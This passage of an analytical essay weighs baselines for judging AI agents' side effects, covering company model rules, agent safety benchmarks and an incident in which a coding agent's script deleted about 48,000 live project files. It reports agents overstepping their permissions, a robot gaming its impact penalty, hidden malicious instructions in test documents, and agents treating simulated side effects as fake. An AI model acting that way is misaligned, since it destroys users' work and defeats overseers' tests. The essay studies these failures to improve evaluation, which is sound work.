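| Collected if the agent did nothing that year | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Score against doing nothing that year | +500 | +3,300 |
| Score if the freelancer had never hired the agent | +500 | +300 |

The last row assumes that without the agent, the freelancer would have gone on collecting 9,000 euros a year. The agent's work has got slightly worse, but its yearly score is more than six times as high. Even if nobody planned this, a company that keeps whichever version scores best will tend to keep versions that let users' own skills and records lapse.

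Depending on an agent isn't necessarily bad, and the 3,300 euros correctly measure what an outage would cost the freelancer, but not how much hiring the agent helped. To measure that, the company has to keep comparing with the freelancer's old way of working, which becomes harder to estimate every year. The score improves because the comparison has changed, as with Armstrong's robot, which disabled itself to reduce its penalty.

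### Several people with different reference points

An agent that serves several people can't always adopt all their reference points at once. Suppose Jack and Jill have 5 million each, but yesterday Jack had less and Jill had more. The agent can give one of them another million, and it weighs a loss twice as much as a gain. If it adopts both reference points, the million counts as 1 when it adds to Jack's gain and as 2 when it reduces Jill's loss, so the agent gives it to Jill, who used to be richer. People who knew the agent worked this way would also have a reason to exaggerate what they had expected. Felt losses may justify breaking bad news gently, but they are a poor basis for dividing money unless the person also has some claim to what they lost.

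Sometimes a person's reference point is what someone else has. *Keeping up with "The Joneses"* (2022) models people who compare their consumption with their neighbours', and shows that a rise in costs can make some of them better off because their neighbours cut back. An agent that adopted this kind of reference point could please its user by making the neighbours poorer. The agent should decline to adopt it, even though the user's envy may be as real as any other feeling.

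Even a reference point that everyone shares can have different effects, depending on what people compare with it. Reck and Seibold first assumed that workers compare only their leisure with what they would have by retiring at the normal age. When they assumed that workers compare their spending too, the benefit of raising that age, counting felt losses, fell from 8,749 to 2,713 euros per worker. It fell because raising the age also raised the level of spending that early retirees fell short of.

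Economists often try to settle such conflicts with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which asks whether the winners could compensate the losers. Hammitt points out that the test's two parts can conflict, and that a large gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) makes this more likely. Suppose Ana wants an agent to book the office she shares with Ben as a quiet room every afternoon, but Ben makes phone calls there and doesn't want it booked.

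| | Would pay at most | Would accept at least |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 to get the quiet room | 120 to go without it |
| Ben | 30 to keep the office as it is | 80 to put up with the quiet room |

Ana can't compensate Ben, since 50 is less than 80, so the change fails the first part. But Ben can't pay Ana enough to give up the idea either, since 30 is less than 120, so it passes the second.

An agent that makes a change only when the winner could compensate the loser would leave the office alone. But if it had already booked the quiet room without asking, the same rule would protect the booking, because Ben couldn't pay Ana enough to cancel it. Whoever gets the agent to act first therefore has an advantage. The agent can avoid giving Ana that advantage by asking Ben before booking the room or, if it has already booked it, by treating the office as it was before the booking as the starting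 point for any discussion.

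## The reference points built into current AI agents, their rules and their tests

Language-model agents seldom have an impact penalty, so they get their reference points from the rules developers write for their behaviour, the examples of good and bad answers used to train them, and the tests of what they do.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models and acknowledge that the models don't fully follow them, so the rules are better evidence of what the companies want than of what their agents do.

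### OpenAI's agreed scope

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec. In September 2025, the company added principles for agents that act in the world, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The version dated 27 October 2025 sets them out at length (OpenAI, 2025).

Under these rules, an agent and its user need a shared understanding of which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop to ask. In one example, a user wants to take a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 before booking anything. If the user agrees and the agent spends $3,900, the agent has kept to the rules, even though the user has much less money than at the start or than if the agent had done nothing. If it spends $4,100 without asking, it has broken the rules, even if the extra money buys a far better hotel. OpenAI makes no exception for out-of-scope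 actions that seem to be in the user's interest. The reference point is what the user agreed to, much as in Hart and Moore's theory of contracts.

Within that scope, the agent should keep side effects to a minimum. OpenAI's examples include spending money, sending emails, deleting files, and even generating text, which can use up the user's time and money. Most of these would not happen if the agent skipped the action, so the natural comparison is the stepwise inaction baseline. Under that baseline, a file that a colleague deletes in the meantime doesn't count as the agent's side effect.

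OpenAI also wants to avoid "bad surprises", meaning "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" from actions the user may not have meant to allow. This adds the user's expectations to the comparison. For example, the money spent on the London hotel is gone for good, but it isn't a bad surprise because the user expected to spend it.

For irreversible steps, the implied reference point is the present state. The agent should prefer steps it can easily undo itself to steps the user would have to undo, and undoing a step means restoring the state just before it. One recommended precaution is to back up the current state, which saves a copy of the reference point. The agent should be careful even when the user has asked for something irreversible. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead.

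The agent should also prepare for a crash or an order to stop halfway through, which is similar to planning with an inaction rollout. Such planning was too pessimistic for Lindner and colleagues' jumping agent, but an agent that moves files may really have to stop partway through.

The model should default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. This usually does little harm for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but it could recreate the problem of the moving car for an agent that is already running a server.

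OpenAI forbids its models to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. This prohibition addresses shutdown more directly than an impact penalty does and doesn't depend on a baseline, but models still have to be trained to obey it.

### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision with five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

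The word "foreseeable" would help with Armstrong and Levinstein's example of a breakfast that decided an election, since nobody could have predicted that effect. But the phrase covers only what a model does, so an agent's failure to mention a full disk it has noticed seems to fall under care instead, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what a model should do in hard cases. Examples meant to teach a reference point can have the same problem. If an agent deletes a user's only copy of their thesis for no reason, it has made things worse by any reference point, so a model trained on that example learns nothing about which one to use when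 they give different answers.

### Anthropic and the cost of not helping

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It generally relies on good judgment rather than strict rules, and reserves rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be very serious or where judgment might fail. It therefore sets no single baseline, but some passages clearly support one comparison over another.

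Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help usually has a downside, though sometimes one worth accepting. Under the inaction baseline, a refusal does no harm by definition. Askell and colleagues instead compare it with the help the person could have had. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets only a vague suggestion to see a doctor. The user is no worse off than before asking, but is worse off than with a clear answer. In Richens and colleagues' terms, the default action is to answer well.

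Claude need not do everything that might help. If a user asks it to fix one bug and it notices others, Askell and colleagues want it to point them out but not necessarily fix them. Saying nothing counts as harmless under an inaction baseline, because the code is no worse than before, but it would fail the user, who presumably wants the whole program to work. Fixing everything could also be wrong, because the user didn't ask for those changes and may have reasons to leave that code alone. Mentioning the bugs serves the user's goal and lets the user decide what to change.

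Claude should also respect standards that users might never think to mention, such as continuing in the programming language they are already using. These standards resemble the entitlements that Kahneman and colleagues studied, because both come from what people in a given setting regard as normal.

Anthropic uses something like the inaction baseline for requests that somebody might misuse. It wants Claude to consider how much its help would add to what is already freely available. If any library has the same information, a refusal prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker when the agent itself does the damage. An agent that wipes a user's disk can't excuse itself by pointing out that a virus might have done it. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful with destructive actions, since asking a person is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

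The two companies treat inaction differently, but the difference is limited. OpenAI's default to inaction applies only when its top-level rules conflict, and OpenAI too lists helpfulness among its general principles.

### How tests decide that an agent changed too much

To score an agent's judgment, a tester must decide what to compare. *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential method for agents that use everyday apps. It simulates nine apps, such as email and shopping, and about 100 people who use them. A program compares the apps' databases before and after each task and lists every record the agent added, changed or removed. Any change that the task doesn't allow counts as collateral damage, and the agent fails.

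The snapshot taken beforehand is a starting-state baseline, while the list of allowed changes is a norm, because somebody decided what the task permitted. The snapshot causes no interference problem because only the agent changes the databases during a run, so the starting state is the same as the state that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. When the test came out, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 49 percent of the normal tasks and 30 percent of the harder ones.

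*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents, instead uses the finished job as its reference point. It compares the final database with the one a correct run would have produced, so failing to act can be as bad as acting wrongly. For example, an agent fails for withholding a refund that is due as well as for giving an unjustified one.

In an invented case, an agent has to cancel Tuesday's meeting in a shared calendar. The three methods would give these results.

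| What happens during the run | Records changed since the start | Only allowed changes? | Matches the finished job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0 | yes | no |
| The agent cancels the meeting | 1 | yes | yes |
| The agent cancels it and deletes a colleague's note | 2 | no | no |
| The agent cancels it while a colleague adds a new meeting | 2 | no | no |

The agent in the last row did nothing wrong, but all three methods score it the same as the one that deleted the note. To tell them apart, a tester needs a log of who made each change, or a second run without the agent. Telling them apart matters more as tests become more realistic. In *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), for example, a simulated customer can also change the shared environment, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the customer's changes with the agent's.

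For coding agents, the best-known check for unintended damage comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which uses real bugs that human programmers have already fixed. The agent's version has to pass the tests that the human fix made succeed, and a set of tests that succeeded both before and after that fix. The agent is therefore not penalized for changing anything the programmer deliberately changed. In effect, the default action is what a competent person did. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to test in that program, so they would still pass if the agent had also emptied a folder elsewhere on the computer.

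Some tests from 2025 look for unsafe behaviour more broadly. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a browser, a file system and messaging tools. It combines scripted checks for particular unsafe results with a language model's assessment of the agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 51.2 percent of the tasks that exposed a safety weakness, and o3-mini in 72.7 percent. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to judge agents, which perform 150 tasks on a desktop computer. Some tasks involve harmful requests or malicious instructions hidden in a document, and others test whether the agent makes a damaging mistake unprompted.

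Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The methods also measure different things. Comparison with a snapshot gives the same result every time but doesn't show whether a change was reasonable. A judge can consider context, but its reference point is whatever it considers normal conduct, and another judge may disagree.

All such tests assume that an agent behaves as it would outside the test. OpenAI therefore tells its models to act as if side effects were real, even when the models are probably in a simulation. An agent that deleted files freely because it thought they were fake would make a test of side effects useless.

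### Do language models prefer inaction?

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of several language models to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people from a representative American sample. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall result, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. The models were also more altruistic in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

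An apparent preference for inaction could be a preference for answering "no", since the questions usually ask whether to do something. Cheung and colleagues checked this by rewording the questions in an experiment with 474 more people. They found omission bias again, but most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", while people were not. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I stop the treatment?" and "Should I continue the treatment?", so its advice would depend on how the user worded the question. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

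Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The results suggest that the biases came largely from that training rather than from the text the models first learned from. This is plausible because people who rate a chatbot's answers may object more readily to a recommendation that hurts somebody than to one that lets harm happen, and the model would then learn to prefer doing nothing.

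This doesn't show that agents are reluctant to act, because the models only gave advice and couldn't carry it out. A model that advises against pulling a lever in a dilemma may still run a command that deletes a folder, because it treats the command as an ordinary step in a coding task and not as a moral decision.

### A reference point for answers, not for the world

One training method takes its reference point directly from prospect theory. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The training data consist of single answers, each with a label saying whether it is desirable or undesirable. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the method calculates

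$$r = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives this answer and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from that copy on average. The value of the answer is then

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(k(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(k(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

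The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and $k$ sets how quickly it flattens. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer give more importance to desirable or undesirable answers. If $z_0$ is 0, $k$ and the weights are 1, and the model has become twice as likely to give a desirable answer, the value rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. Training adjusts the model to raise these values, so it gives desirable answers more often and undesirable ones less often.

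Like the value function, the method uses a reference point and has diminishing sensitivity. But it compares probabilities of answers, and its formula contains nothing about the state of a user's files or bank account. If the people labelling the data mark a destructive command as undesirable, the model will learn to avoid it, but the judgment that deleting the files was a loss comes from the labellers, not from $z_0$.

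### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had destroyed a project on a Windows computer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* noted that the post had since disappeared. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, written for a Russian security news site. It relies on the developer's own analysis, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

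The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror (a copy) of the project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the task as rebuilding a testing environment, part of a larger repair to software for analysing stock options. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy.

The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. The script deleted 55,550 files in total, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer concluded that the other 48,218 were live project files. The script also damaged the local Git data, which held the project's history, and there was no up-to-date copy elsewhere.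 The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

This deletion counts as a loss under every baseline, provided the comparison covers the script's whole run. The files existed at the start and just before the script ran, and they would presumably still exist if the agent had never acted or had skipped that one step. The request to update a mirror also didn't give permission to delete the original. A snapshot with no list of allowed changes would count all 55,550 files as losses, including the 7,332 that the agent had reason to delete.

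The comparison is less straightforward if each time step lasts one second. The script deleted an average of about 470 live files a second. Without a rollout, the stepwise inaction baseline would penalize the agent only for the files deleted in the second when it launched the script, because the script would then keep running even if the agent did nothing. If the penalty counted all changes, it would even penalize the agent for stopping the script, as it did the car at the red light for braking. With a rollout, the penalty at launch would cover the full loss, provided the rollout correctly predicted what the script would do.

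The agent probably failed to meet that last condition. Its script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so a prediction based on the same mistake would have shown only the old mirror disappearing. Changing the baseline can't correct a wrong prediction, but some of OpenAI's suggested precautions don't depend on a correct one. A dry run that listed the files to delete without deleting them could have shown 55,550 files instead of 7,332, and a backup would have made the mistake reversible. A sandbox that restricts which files a command can touch might also have helped, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without an additional Linux system.

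The verdicts no longer agree if the drive holding both the project and its mirror was going to fail that evening and permanently destroy the same 48,218 files, and neither the agent nor the developer knew.

| Reference point | Reported incident | Drive about to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 48,218 files lost | 48,218 files lost |
| Never having acted, checked the next day | 48,218 files lost | no loss |
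| Present state, just before the script ran | 48,218 files lost | 48,218 files lost |
| Skipping only the script, checked when it finished | 48,218 files lost | 48,218 files lost |
| Skipping only the script, checked the next day | 48,218 files lost | no loss |
| What the developer's request allowed | breach | breach |

Under the inaction baseline, a check the next day would show no loss because the drive would have destroyed the files anyway, but a check at noon would show the full loss. An afternoon without the files may matter a great deal if the developer had a deadline at five.

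Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, both versions involve harm if the default utility is that of having an intact project. In the second version, the files were gone before the drive could destroy them, so the script caused the loss, just as Batman's heart attack caused his death.

The agent also exceeded its permission in both versions, but the developer's claim to compensation might be much smaller in the second. Following the reasoning about the test well on land without oil, a court would ask what the developer would have had if the agent had done the job properly, and by the next morning the developer would have had a broken drive.

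The answer changes again if the mirror was supposed to be a complete copy on a different drive. If the agent had done nothing, the old mirror would have survived, but the current project would still have been lost. If it had done what the developer asked, the developer would have had an up-to-date copy of all 48,218 files.
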